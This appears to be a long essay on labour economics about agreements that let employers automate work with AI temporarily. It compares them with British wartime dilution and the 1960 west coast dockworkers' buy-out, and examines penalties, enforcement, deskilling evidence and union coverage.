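*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) defines the saving from an automated task as the worker's wage minus the cost of the AI system. If the system gets cheaper and wages do not fall, the saving rises. A fixed penalty that at first deters an employer from breaking the promise can then become too small.

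Suppose an insurer lets an AI system take over 100 claims-handling posts for two years. It agrees to pay $20,000 for each working day after that until it returns the work to people. Each post costs $1,500 a week in pay and benefits. The system costs $1,200 a week per post in the first year, and this cost halves every year. All of these figures, including the yearly halving, are assumptions.

| Year | Weekly AI cost per post | Weekly saving per post | Breach pays above, if the penalty is certain | Breach pays above, if its chance is one in two |
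|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,200 | $300 | 333 posts | 166 posts |
| 2 | $600 | $900 | 111 posts | 55 posts |
| 3 | $300 | $1,200 | 83 posts | 41 posts |
| 4 | $150 | $1,350 | 74 posts | 37 posts |

When the two sides sign, the promise looks safe because the penalty of $100,000 a week is more than three times the insurer's weekly saving of $30,000. By the time the promise falls due at the start of the third year, the saving has risen to $120,000 a week, so the insurer would gain $20,000 a week by breaking the promise and paying the full penalty.

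If the system does the same work as the people it replaced, the insurer can save at most their pay of $1,500 a week. The insurer can gain more than that if the system handles more claims than they did.

### What a buy-out is worth

Going back to the old method may not be best for either side. In the third year, keeping the system saves the insurer $120,000 a week. Suppose the former claims handlers would together lose $70,000 a week by not getting their posts back, after allowing for what they can earn elsewhere. Any weekly payment from the insurer to the handlers between those two amounts leaves both sides better off than reversion. At $95,000 a week, each side gains $25,000.

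But the insurer will also compare the price with the cost of breaking its promise. If it has a 50% chance of paying the $100,000 penalty, it will offer no more than $50,000 a week. The workers might accept, because a breach could leave them with nothing, but they would be $20,000 a week worse off than if the insurer had kept its promise.

If the expected penalty were more than $120,000 a week, the insurer would no longer gain by breaking the promise. It would have to revert or offer the workers at least $70,000. The AI system would probably stay whether the penalty was weak or strong, so a stronger penalty would mainly get the workers a better price. This supports Cole's view in 1918 that the unions should recover their rules before anyone offered to buy those rules out.

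Dockworkers on the west coast of the United States negotiated a large buy-out in 1960. Their union, the ILWU, had rules that limited the weight of loads, set the size of gangs and required men to handle some cargo more than once. According to Keesling's *An Analysis of the West Coast Longshoring Productivity Trends* (1979), the union could see trucks and railways taking cargo from the ships, and decided that change was inevitable and that it should sell the rules while it could.

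The employers' organisation, the Pacific Maritime Association (PMA), agreed to add $5 million a year for five and a half years to an existing fund of $1.5 million. Trustees from both sides ran the fund. Under PMA's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960), the fund would top up the men's pay if the new methods reduced their hours, but not if a decline in trade did. Employers could use labour-saving machinery, and the minimum number of men in a ship's hold fell from the customary eight to four.

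Both sides did well at first. The port of San Francisco was busy, partly because of the Vietnam War, and by 1966 the fund had built up $13 million. FoundSF's *Mechanization on the Waterfront* reports that the union distributed $1,200 bonuses to the 10,000 full-time men. The next contract continued the fund with $34.5 million over five years but dropped the pay guarantee. In 1971 the dockers began a 134-day strike, with container work and a new guarantee among the main issues. They won 36 hours' guaranteed pay a week, financed by a levy of $1 a ton on some container cargo.

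Employers committed about $64 million to the fund up to 1971. Keesling estimated that they saved nearly $4.1 billion in labour costs between 1960 and 1977. The figures cover different periods, and much of the saving came from new equipment, not from the end of the old rules. Dockers' pay also rose. Still, the comparison shows the danger of selling a right for a fixed sum before anyone knows how much the technology will save. The later levy was better in this respect because it grew with cargo volume. Lincoln Fairley, the union's former research director, was more favourable, calling the dockers' setback "only temporary" in a book quoted by Air Freight News.

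### People who are not at the table

The 1960 fund covered only men already fully registered. Other men on the docks had no claim to it, and neither did anyone who might have found work there later. Under Britain's 1919 Act, dilutees similarly could not veto a deal between their employer and the craft union.

A buy-out can benefit everyone who signs it and still do more harm than good. In the insurer's case, a payment of $95,000 a week produces a combined gain of $50,000. If agency staff and people who would have joined as trainees lose $60,000 a week, the harm exceeds that gain, and neither the insurer nor the union has to take those losses into account.

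Other firms may lose as well. In the model by Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, displaced workers spend less, which reduces sales throughout an industry. Suppose a worker who spends half of their income on the industry's products loses a wage of $1,500 a week and replaces 30 per cent of it. The worker's income falls by $1,050 a week, so the industry loses $525 a week in sales. If the industry consists of ten equal firms, the one that automated the job bears $52.50 of this loss and its rivals bear the other $472.50.

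Severance pay of $200 a week would reduce the industry's loss to $425, because the worker would spend half of the payment on its products. To remove the loss, the employer would have to replace all of the missing income. An agreement among five of the ten firms would not fully solve the problem either, because those five would still ignore the half of the loss that fell on the other firms.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that only a tax on each automated task would fully correct the problem. In this example, the tax would be $472.50 a week. Their result depends on displaced workers failing to recover their earnings. If these workers quickly found jobs at the same pay, demand would recover. If they don't, a generous settlement at one firm cannot protect people and businesses outside it.

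### Making a breach more expensive

An employer and a union can agree in advance on devices that make a breach less profitable. Each acts on a different part of the calculation:

| Device | What it changes | Cost | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indexed penalty | The fine rises with pay or with the employer's saving | The employer takes on a larger risk and may refuse to sign | It deters little if punishment is unlikely |
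| Money in escrow | The workers can collect more quickly and surely | The employer has to tie up cash | It stops deterring once the employer has lost the deposit |
| Automatic lapse of permission | The employer must seek a renewal | Work may stop suddenly if staff are not ready | The employer can carry on without permission |
| Staged rollout | Fewer jobs are at stake at first, and later stages depend on compliance | The employer waits longer for the full saving | The threat disappears at the last stage |
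| Retained staff | Reverting becomes cheaper and quicker | The employer pays people for work the system could do | Later agreements may reduce their number |
| Outside audit | Detection becomes more likely | The employer pays fees and must open its records | An auditor can find a breach but not punish it |

**Indexed penalties.** The insurer could promise to pay the full current wage of every post it failed to restore. For 100 posts, that would be $150,000 a week, which would cancel any saving on the same work if payment were certain. If the chance of payment were one in two, the rate would have to double. But courts may object to penalties that go beyond compensation. Klein and colleagues cite a 1952 New York case in which an arbitrator ordered a newspaper union to pay $2,000 in damages, and a further $5,000 if it broke its contract again. A court struck out the $5,000 on technical grounds.

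The insurer might place a year's penalties, $5.2 million, in escrow with a trustee, who would pay the workers if the posts were not restored by the agreed date. The union would not have to win a case and then collect the money. But at a saving of $120,000 a week, the insurer would recover the deposit in about 43 weeks and profit from the breach after that, so the deposit would need topping up. The west coast dock agreement included a similar penalty for the union. If the union stopped work in breach of the agreement or defied an arbitrator, employers could withhold up to $13,650 a day from the fund, about a day's share of their yearly contribution.

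An agreement could make the insurer's permission lapse automatically on a fixed date unless the union renewed it in writing. The software licence could expire on the same day, although the insurer could buy another. Like the peach pickers, the union could then demand a very high price at the last moment. Setting an early date for renewal talks would reduce that risk.

A staged rollout would give the insurer a strong reason to comply until the final stage begins. If it started with 20 posts, a breach in the third year would save it $24,000 a week, but it would lose permission to automate the other 80, worth $96,000 a week. Once the final stage begins, the union needs some other protection.

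**Retained staff.** According to PMA's *Contract Highlights*, west coast port employers won the right to introduce automation from 2008. In return, they accepted minimum staffing at automated terminals and gave union members the work of maintaining and repairing the equipment. If the insurer kept 20 people handling claims, it would give up $24,000 a week in the third year, but those people could train others, provided they kept their skills.

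**Audit.** Raising the chance of punishment from one in ten to one in two has the same effect as multiplying the fine by five. In the 1919 example, the break-even would rise from ten jobs to 50. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) recommends that workers have independent technical advice, and that both sides check after deployment whether workers have been redeployed as promised. At the insurer, an auditor could sample claims and trace who or what decided each one. The union should have a say in choosing the auditor, because an auditor who depends on the employer for future work has a reason to overlook problems.

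Someone must then have the power to rule on what the auditor finds. At the west coast ports, an arbitrator appointed jointly by PMA and the union does this. *Bargaining and Hold-up* (Gabuthy and Muthoo, 2018) finds, in a model of a firm and its workforce, that the mere presence of an arbitrator can partly make up for what the contract leaves out and encourage both sides to invest.

Small improvements in enforcement may achieve very little. *The Political Coase Theorem* (Galiani, Torrens and Yanguas, 2014) reports an experiment in which only large increases in players' ability to commit significantly raised their joint gains. Players did cooperate more than the model predicted when commitment was weak, so even a poorly enforced promise may influence behaviour. An audit that raised the insurer's chance of paying the original penalty from one in four to one in two would double the expected penalty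 to $50,000 a week, but the insurer would still gain $70,000 a week by breaking the promise. If the penalty were also raised to twice the workers' pay, the expected penalty would be $150,000 a week, and the insurer would lose money by breaking the promise.

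## Would the skilled workers still be there when an AI agreement ended?

A promise to give work back is of little use if nobody can still do the work. A heavy fine could force an employer to reopen a turner's job, but filling it required someone who had normally served an apprenticeship of five or seven years. Although British engineering firms could still find craftsmen in 1919, an employer might struggle to find their equivalents at the end of an AI agreement, because staff had lost the skill or too few people had entered the occupation.

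### Apprentices and returning soldiers

Early in 1915, the Admiralty and the War Office began issuing badges that protected indispensable workers from recruitment, to stop munitions works from losing more men to voluntary enlistment. By the summer, the Admiralty had issued 400,000 badges and the War Office 80,000 (Parker 1957, *Manpower*). Not all of these workers were craftsmen, but many craftsmen spent the war in the workshops. Dilution generally left them the work that still needed a craftsman, so they kept using their skills.

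Many skilled men who joined the army also kept using their skills. In July 1918 the Minister of National Service, Sir Auckland Geddes, told the Commons that the "vast majority" of skilled men in the forces were working at their trade in technical units, where casualties were low. Hansard records no supporting figures, and Geddes had reason to be reassuring, since an MP had just asked whether conscription was endangering the supply of engineers. It is unclear how many craftsmen eventually came back.

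The army had also called up apprentices, mainly fit young men born in 1898 and 1899. When an MP asked in April 1918 what would happen to their training, the government's spokesman replied that such hardships were inevitable and that the government could make no arrangement for them (Hansard, 1918). But the younger apprentices stayed at work, and Geddes said their number had greatly increased because the industry had expanded.

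After the Armistice the government set up a scheme, described in Hansard (1919), that gave returning apprentices a shortened term and much better pay. Once an apprentice reached the age at which he would have qualified but for the war, the state paid him a third of the journeyman's rate. His employer then made his wage up to at least three quarters of that rate in the first year of training and five sixths in the second. If a journeyman earned 80 shillings a week, the apprentice would get 60 shillings in the first year, with 26s. 8d. from the state and 33s. 4d. from his employer.

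By July 1920, more than 38,000 men across all trades had completed or were completing their interrupted apprenticeships. Men who had joined the forces too young to start an apprenticeship did worse. The Minister of Labour, Thomas Macnamara, acknowledged that they could not sign on as skilled men, and according to Hansard (1920), the state had trained only about 1,000 of them.

The gap of about four years therefore did limited damage. It was short compared with a working life, most of the older men had kept in practice, and there were plenty of apprentices to succeed them. If firms had stopped taking apprentices in 1914, restoring the craft rules in 1919 would have been much harder, because no new craftsmen would have replaced those who had died or retired.

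Training became a greater worry later. In 1924 the Minister of Labour, Tom Shaw, said that a considerable number of boys in engineering served no apprenticeship and many did repetition work (Hansard, 1924). A firm that taught each boy only one operation would eventually run short of craftsmen, even if it dismissed none.

### Doctors working without AI

Some of the most direct evidence on whether people get worse at a task after using AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. AI can mark possible polyps on the screen. A common measure of doctors' skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma, a growth that may become cancerous.

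Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced an AI system for colonoscopy late in 2021. The doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The centres then used the system on some days and not on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with those done without it in the three months after.

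The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations to 22.4 per cent of 648. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall ran from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the true effect could have been small or very large. After the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31 per cent lower. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed.

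The date determined which patients had AI, but the main comparison was between two periods, and something other than AI might also have changed between them. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* mentions seasonal variation, a different mix of patients and trends over time. It found no other study with direct evidence that doctors had lost skill through using AI. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also advised against blaming AI alone.

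A Norwegian trial came closer to the situation at the end of a temporary agreement, because its doctors gave the system up. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. They counted the examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more:

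| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9 per cent | 39.5 per cent | 36.3 per cent |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3 per cent | 26.7 per cent | 27.2 per cent |

The less experienced doctors did better while they had the system. After it was removed, neither group's results differed significantly from those at the start. The experienced doctors' results make a fall as large as the Polish one unlikely, but they don't rule out a smaller one. These doctors had not done any better with the system, though, so they may never have relied on it much.

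The results for the less experienced group are harder to interpret. These doctors were still learning, and their last phase came on average about a year and a half after their first, so ordinary practice could have hidden some loss of skill. Three of the seven also performed 25 examinations or fewer in the last phase.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary, since the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days while the Norwegians had stopped. The Polish figures fit this idea fairly well. About 47 per cent of the later examinations were done without AI, so the doctors had plenty of unaided practice. They seem more likely to have got used to looking less carefully than to have forgotten in three months what an adenoma looks like. They might lose that habit soon after they stopped using AI.

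Other studies found a gain. Okumura and colleagues followed doctors for three years after their hospital introduced AI and found that detection without AI did not decline. Doctors who already had high detection rates improved faster. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* called this a "reassuring signal", though three years of ordinary experience may explain part of the result. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), a study of only six doctors, found that those who had trained with AI later performed better than those trained conventionally.

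These results suggest that experienced people can use an AI assistant for some months and then work without it, perhaps after a short period of readjustment. They are much less informative about an agreement that hands over a whole task, because the doctors in every study still steered the camera, watched the screen and decided what to remove. A translator whose employer gives all first drafts to an AI system for three years gets no practice at writing them.

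### Fewer beginners

A profession can also lose a skill because too few people start learning it. In a November 2026 report, the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US estimated that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than if growth had continued on its 2005–2019 path. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers wrote that the missing workers had not lost their jobs: "They're not being hired in the first place."

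*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) stresses that the researchers name AI only as a possible cause. Higher interest rates and the end of the post-pandemic hiring boom may account for part of the gap. The estimate also assumes that the earlier trend would have continued.

The report's figures on job advertisements bear more directly on training. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of advertisements in the year to June 2026 was 3 to 8 per cent below its average since 2021, while the share across the whole economy barely changed. If entry-level jobs had averaged 20 per cent of advertisements in one of these industries, an 8 per cent fall would take them to 18.4 per cent. The decline is modest, and the comparison does not isolate the effect of AI, because the industries that use it most may also have hired most freely during the pandemic.

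Some groups have done much worse. Palmer's *AI Created Recession-Like Job Market for Some New Grads* (2026) reports data suggesting that recent graduates in computer science and related fields faced a job market as hard as in a major recession. Entry-level technology hiring in New York City has "plummeted", according to the Center for an Urban Future's *Strengthening NYC's Entry-Level Tech Pathways in the Age of AI* (2026).

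Lichtenberg (2026), in *Entry-level work didn't disappear, PwC finds with 'seniorization'*, describes a different explanation from the consultancy PwC, which believes employers still offer entry-level jobs but now ask for abilities that young applicants seldom have. This would do little to reassure a union with a reversion clause, because nobody learns the work in a beginner's job that requires already being able to do it.

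Why firms stopped hiring juniors matters a great deal for AI policy, but less for the value of the clause. Whether the cause was AI, interest rates or a pandemic boom, there will be fewer experienced people to hire when the agreement ends.

### Posts left empty

Local 34-UNITE HERE, the clerical and technical union at Yale University, published a report in October 2026 on what it calls "passive automation". An employer uses AI to do more of the administrative work and then does not replace people who resign or retire, which clauses against layoffs do not prevent.

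The union is a party to the dispute it describes. It published the report while negotiating a new contract, and it accuses Yale of introducing AI without the notice their agreement requires. Yale says that using AI is voluntary. In the union's survey of March 2025, 719 of 2,455 respondents (29 per cent) said their department used AI or automation. The survey recorded how widely members had noticed the technology but didn't count the posts it had replaced.

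Union membership fell about 4 per cent, from 4,112 in April 2025 to 3,933 in the October 2026 report. Yale imposed a hiring freeze in June 2025 and offered a retirement incentive in April 2026, according to *Yale clerical workers say automation is eroding their jobs* (Deminne, 2026), an article sympathetic to the union. Either measure could have reduced membership without any AI, but AI may have made it easier for managers to leave the posts empty afterwards. The membership figures don't show how much each factor contributed.

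Workers can stop using a skill while staying in their jobs, as the report's account of Tamera Sternberger shows. Sternberger, who works in Yale's fundraising office, used to spend weeks drafting and revising appeals to donors. She says her managers now produce almost all of this text with AI, and she mostly organises the practical side of events. She could probably go back to drafting next year, but if she left, Yale might replace her with somebody good at running events who had never written an appeal.

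A small calculation shows how quickly unfilled vacancies can shrink a team. Suppose a publisher has 40 translators when an AI system takes over their first drafts, and it replaces nobody who leaves. If a fraction *q* of the remaining staff leaves each year, 40 × (1 − *q*)^*t* will be left after *t* years:

| Leaving each year | After 3 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 34 | 31 | 24 |
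| 10 per cent | 29 | 24 | 14 |
| 15 per cent | 25 | 18 | 8 |

The rates are assumptions. Yale's union shrank by only about 3 per cent a year over the eighteen months, after counting new recruits. An average rate also doesn't show which workers leave. The most experienced people retire first, and they are best able to teach the others.

The publisher could rebuild the team, but this would take longer the more people had gone. Suppose training a translator takes two years, each qualified translator can teach one newcomer at a time, and nobody leaves during the rebuilding. If the team had shrunk by 10 per cent a year for five years, the 24 people left could train the missing 16 in a single round. After ten years, the 14 who remained could train only 14 newcomers in the first round, and the last 12 would have to wait for a second. The publisher would then need four years to get back to 40, and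 more if the 14 first had to recover their own skill. It could instead hire experienced translators from other firms, unless those firms had also stopped recruiting.

To prevent this, a promise to retain staff would have to specify a number of posts and require the publisher to fill vacancies. If 10 per cent of the staff left each year and the publisher replaced half of them, it would still have 31 people after five years, provided that the newcomers did enough translation to learn the job. The engineers had tried to limit the number of apprentices, but a union that expected to take work back from an AI system would need a minimum number of trainees.

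## Where does the comparison between dilution and AI fail?

British firms could restore craft work in 1919 partly because the craftsmen were still there. Employers and unions that make a temporary AI agreement may not have that advantage. Several other conditions have also changed since the First World War, and most of these changes make it harder to give work back to people, though a few make it easier.

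Writers on AI and work usually compare the present with periods other than 1915–1919. TUC (2025) cites nineteenth-century debates on "the machinery question" and twentieth-century industrial automation as times when unions influenced technological change. Knowable Magazine's *Lessons for AI from the Industrial Revolution* draws on the mechanised mills. The closest comparison is probably Truthdig's *AI and the Uncertain Future of Work*, which opens with Frederick Taylor, the pioneer of scientific management, timing a lathe operator in Philadelphia in the late 1880s to break up the metal cutter's job. Dilution later broke up jobs in the same trade in much the same way, but Taylor meant the change to be permanent. No published work seems to treat the promise of 1915 as a model for AI agreements. This section therefore infers from the wartime record and current contracts whether each difference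 helps or hinders reversal.

### An end date without a peace

Everybody understood that dilution was permitted because of the war, and everybody could see that the fighting had stopped on 11 November 1918. The war's legal end was much less clear, and after 1945 ministers kept postponing the legal end of the Second World War. An AI agreement can avoid that problem by setting an end date, such as 31 December 2028, which makes the duty to restore earlier working practices easier to draft.

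A fixed end date for AI will be harder to defend than the end of dilution was. After the Armistice, employers could no longer argue that the army needed women on their shell lathes. A publisher that wants to keep its AI system on 1 January 2029 will have the same reasons as the day before, and the union will have to insist on a date that the two sides picked more or less arbitrarily. They could instead agree to end the system's use if something measurable happened, such as its error rate rising above 2 per cent, but then a system that stayed below that rate would never have to go.

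### Guarantor, customer and legislator

In 1915 the state guaranteed the promise, bought the shells and could change the law. Because it was also the customer, the bargain cost employers much less. Wrigley (1991), in *Recent Findings of Research in Economic & Social History*, explains that employers could pass on rising labour costs because the government bought so much of their output, and that foreign rivals were unlikely to undercut them. This protection ended with the war. But the 1919 Act covered other British munitions firms too, so an employer who restored a craft rule could at least expect his domestic competitors to face the same duty.

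A private firm that signs an AI agreement on its own has no such assurance. Suppose an accountancy firm's system processes an invoice for 50p, while its clerks process one for £2. If the firm goes back to using clerks and its rivals don't, it must charge more or earn less, and either could eventually put the clerks out of work. Competition therefore makes the promise harder to keep, even for an employer who wants to.

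Agreements covering a whole industry reduce the problem, as the Hollywood writers' contract does among the studios that signed it. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* notes that some European agreements also operate above company level, and cites a European study in which 20 per cent of services-sector unions reported an agreement on AI covering an organisation or a sector, and 42 per cent were in talks about one. A government could also use its buying power, as Britain's did in 1915. For example, a ministry that buys translations could require all bidders to honour their agreements with their staff.

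### When the work grows

Most of the dilutees' jobs disappeared when peace ended most of the demand for shells, but demand for work done with AI may well grow. *AI and the Economy* (2026) describes how earlier automation cut costs, expanded output and created new industries, which raised total employment over the long run, though it leaves open whether AI will have the same effect.

A promise to return work to people is harder to keep if the business has grown. Suppose a translation agency has 20 translators, who each draft 50 documents a month, or 1,000 altogether. It switches to AI drafts and cuts its prices, and orders rise to 5,000 a month. If it has promised that people will again write every first draft, it must find 80 more translators or turn away four fifths of its orders. If it has promised only that people will again draft 1,000 documents a month, it needs just the original 20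 translators. The second promise is much easier to keep, but people would then draft only a fifth of the agency's work. An agreement should therefore specify whether its baseline is an amount of work or a share of it.

A growing industry can also make reversal less necessary, as it did for British engineers after 1945, but only if the extra output takes people to produce. If the agency used one editor for every 1,000 AI drafts, it would need only five editors for all 5,000 documents.

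### Who has to make way

Restoring the craft rules in 1919 meant shutting out people who had done the work well and needed the wages, including disabled ex-servicemen. Software has no comparable claim to the work, so an employer can let a licence expire without having to redeploy the system or face opposition in Parliament on its behalf. This is probably the greatest advantage an AI agreement has over dilution.

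The advantage shrinks as people come to depend on the AI system. Customers get used to having their questions answered at midnight, and suppliers connect their ordering software to the system. A hospital that uses AI to code patient records may hire people to check the results. If the hospital then gave the coding back to its former staff, the checkers would have much the same complaint as the dilutees.

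Unions could also recruit dilutees and demand the same pay for them as for craftsmen, which they can't do with software. The share of women workers who belonged to a union rose from 8.0 per cent to 15.9 per cent between 1914 and 1918, according to 1914-1918-online. Where a dilutee received the craftsman's full rate, the employer had less reason to prefer her. An AI system has no wage to raise, so a union would have to bargain for a charge on each automated task to get the same effect.

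AI may also take simple work away from newcomers, whereas dilution gave them repetitive jobs that craftsmen had done. CEPS (2025), a Brussels think tank, describes an early hope that AI would help less experienced staff take on complex tasks. That would have been quite close to dilution, with AI helping them as the turret lathe helped wartime newcomers. CEPS then reports newer evidence that generative AI does best at the simple tasks that firms give to juniors. If so, AI keeps newcomers out, and fewer people learn the trade before the agreement ends.

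An employer can use AI to replace skilled workers with less skilled ones as well as with software. Crowston and Bolici, in *Deskilling and upskilling with generative AI systems*, reviewed studies of the technology in use and concluded that deskilling, or a levelling of ability between workers, was a common outcome. Levelling would let an employer replace an expert with a cheaper worker who has an AI assistant. To reverse the change, the employer would have to dismiss this human dilutee as well as switch off the system.

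### A tool that changes during the contract

A turret lathe did much the same work in 1918 as in 1915. The women who ran these lathes got faster with practice, but the machine limited their speed, and a different job usually meant more training. An AI supplier can improve its system overnight and extend it to tasks that nobody discussed when the contract was signed. In June 2025, CEPS listed drafting emails, checking spreadsheets and summarising meeting notes as tasks that AI performed reliably, but by the end of 2026 AI systems could do far more.

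This makes reversal harder because the permission can grow without anyone asking for more. Suppose a contract allows an insurer to use AI to "assist with claims". In 2027 the system drafts customer letters. After an update in 2028 it also decides all claims under £5,000, and a manager approves its decisions in batches. The insurer has installed nothing new and can argue that the system is still only assisting. In 1916 a similar extension would have meant putting another newcomer at another machine, where the turners could see her. The insurer's contract would need to list the permitted tasks and treat each addition as a new departure requiring notice.

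### Work that nobody did before

The restoration Act of 1919 did not cover new industries, because they had no pre-war practice to restore. AI can create the same difficulty inside an old firm. An insurer might have its system telephone every policyholder once a year to check whether their cover still suits them, which would have been too expensive with human callers. Stopping the calls would be fairly simple, as with Politico's two AI products. But the claims handlers could not ask for the calls back, which had never been their work, even if the calls gradually reduced the number of claims they handled.

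Major Hills, an MP, raised a related problem with pay in July 1919. He told the Commons that women would be able to work in the new trades, and that without some regulation of their wages there would be "serious undercutting" (Hansard). A reversion clause cannot cover new work, so a union has to settle the terms for it in advance. It might agree with the insurer, for instance, that any new kind of contact with customers belongs to the claims department.

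### Union coverage then and now

In 1911, 29.2 per cent of workers in metals and engineering belonged to a union, according to 1914-1918-online. Recent figures come from Department for Business and Trade's *Trade union membership, UK, 1995 to 2025* (2026) and Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Union Members* (2026):

| Workers in 2025 | Union members | Covered by a collective agreement |
|---|---|---|
| UK, private sector | 12.1 per cent | 19.5 per cent |
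| UK, public sector | 48.5 per cent | 89.6 per cent |
| US, private sector | 5.9 per cent | 6.8 per cent |
| US, public sector | 32.9 per cent | 36.4 per cent |
| US, education, training and library occupations | 32.5 per cent | 35.9 per cent |
| US, office and administrative support | 8.7 per cent | 9.9 per cent |
| US, computer and mathematical occupations | 3.7 per cent | 4.4 per cent |
| US, insurance industry | 1.2 per cent | 1.8 per cent |

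The British coverage figures come from employers and are rather generous. The Department for Business and Trade's *Trade union membership UK 1995 to 2025 technical information* explains that they can include pay agreed with a workers' committee instead of a union. In a separate survey of employees, only 13.3 per cent of those in the private sector said a union agreement affected their pay and conditions.

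Even the engineers' 29.2 per cent understates their wartime strength. Union membership in metals and engineering rose by 108.8 per cent during the war. If the workforce grew by a quarter to a half, the share in a union would have reached between 41 and 49 per cent. This estimate is rough because it starts from the 1911 share and assumes how much the workforce grew. The labour shortage helped unions recruit, as did the government's insistence that employers recognise them. British metalworkers were also already used to collective bargaining. Wrigley counts 230,000 under collective agreements in 1913, compared with 1,376 in Germany.

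The wartime pledge applied whether or not a worker belonged to a union, because the Munitions of War Act covered controlled establishments as a whole. An American union contract protects only the employees the union represents, and about 93% of private-sector employees have no such contract. British private-sector agreements are also narrow, since nearly three quarters of the jobs they cover come under a deal for a single organisation or workplace.

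Low coverage makes reversal harder because fewer workers can obtain a promise of it or strike to enforce one. *The Social Impact of Generative LLM-Based AI* (2024) argues that preventing job losses from new technology has historically depended on strong unions and strong labour regulation. The Economic Policy Institute wants Congress to strengthen bargaining through bills such as the PRO Act. Education is better placed than most sectors, which may be why so many of the AI clauses agreed so far come from American colleges and universities.

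However, the engineers owed part of their strength to the war. Total union membership fell from 8,493,000 at the end of 1920 to 6,793,000 a year later, according to the Minister of Labour (Hansard, 1922). The engineers had secured their Act when membership was near its peak, and they had to defend its results after the unions had lost a fifth of their members. A union in an insurance office today would start from a much weaker position, although it would have less strength to lose in a slump.

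### Software logs as a record of departures

Recording what changed should be easier now. An AI system can automatically log each task it performs, the software version used, who approved the result and what they altered. An invented entry might read: "Claim 48213, 14 February 2028. Letter drafted by version 6. Approved by handler 12 after 35 seconds, no changes." A year of such entries would show, for example, that the system's share of letters drafted rose from 30 per cent in January to 90 per cent in December. The lists and forms from the two world wars were far less detailed.

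But a log begins only when the employer switches the system on, so it doesn't record how many people wrote the letters before, how long they took or who dealt with the difficult cases. The wartime record of departures had a similar gap. To establish a baseline, the insurer and the union would have to survey the department for perhaps three months before the system arrived, and each keep a signed copy of the results.

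The log may also be incomplete. It doesn't record what staff do with AI through their personal accounts, and a supplier may delete entries after a few months. An approval after 35 seconds suggests that nobody read the letter carefully, but doesn't prove it. If only the employer holds the log, the union will depend on the employer for its evidence, as unions did in the First World War.

Employers can also use a detailed log against their staff, since it measures how fast each person works. *Surveillance, Spacing, Screaming and Scabbing* (2026) is about how digital technology helps employers break unions. The insurer could limit this risk by giving the union monthly totals and a sample of entries without names, and showing the rest only to an independent auditor. The logs could prove exactly what the AI system had done, but to prove what it had replaced, the union would also need a survey from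 before the change and its own copy. With both, software logs would be much better evidence than the wartime records.

### How much weight the precedent can bear

The best argument for learning from dilution is that the engineers' gains from restoration were limited and brief even under favourable conditions. They had a government guarantee and an Act of Parliament, their unions were growing, and demand for the diluted work collapsed. A promise from one private employer to a smaller union is likely to be weaker still. The problems of dates, baselines and penalties also arise in peacetime, whenever workers give something up now in return for getting it back later.

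AI automation can be easier to reverse than dilution was. The engineers were asking employers to remove people and reorganise workshops, whereas an office can sometimes switch off an AI system in an afternoon. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia, for example, quickly reversed its redundancies. A union that took 1919 as its model might therefore refuse a short trial that would have been easy to end. It might also conclude from the dilutees' departure that promises to revert usually work. That mistake would be more dangerous, because the armistice took away the dilutees' work and AI adoption will have no equivalent event.

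The objection is strongest for short agreements. For the first few months, the former staff still have their skills, customers have not yet adapted to the change, and the system does roughly what it did when the two sides signed. Over a three-year agreement, the employer may take on more work, supplier updates may extend the system to new tasks, and the former staff may leave. The union could then find reversal harder than the engineers did in 1919.
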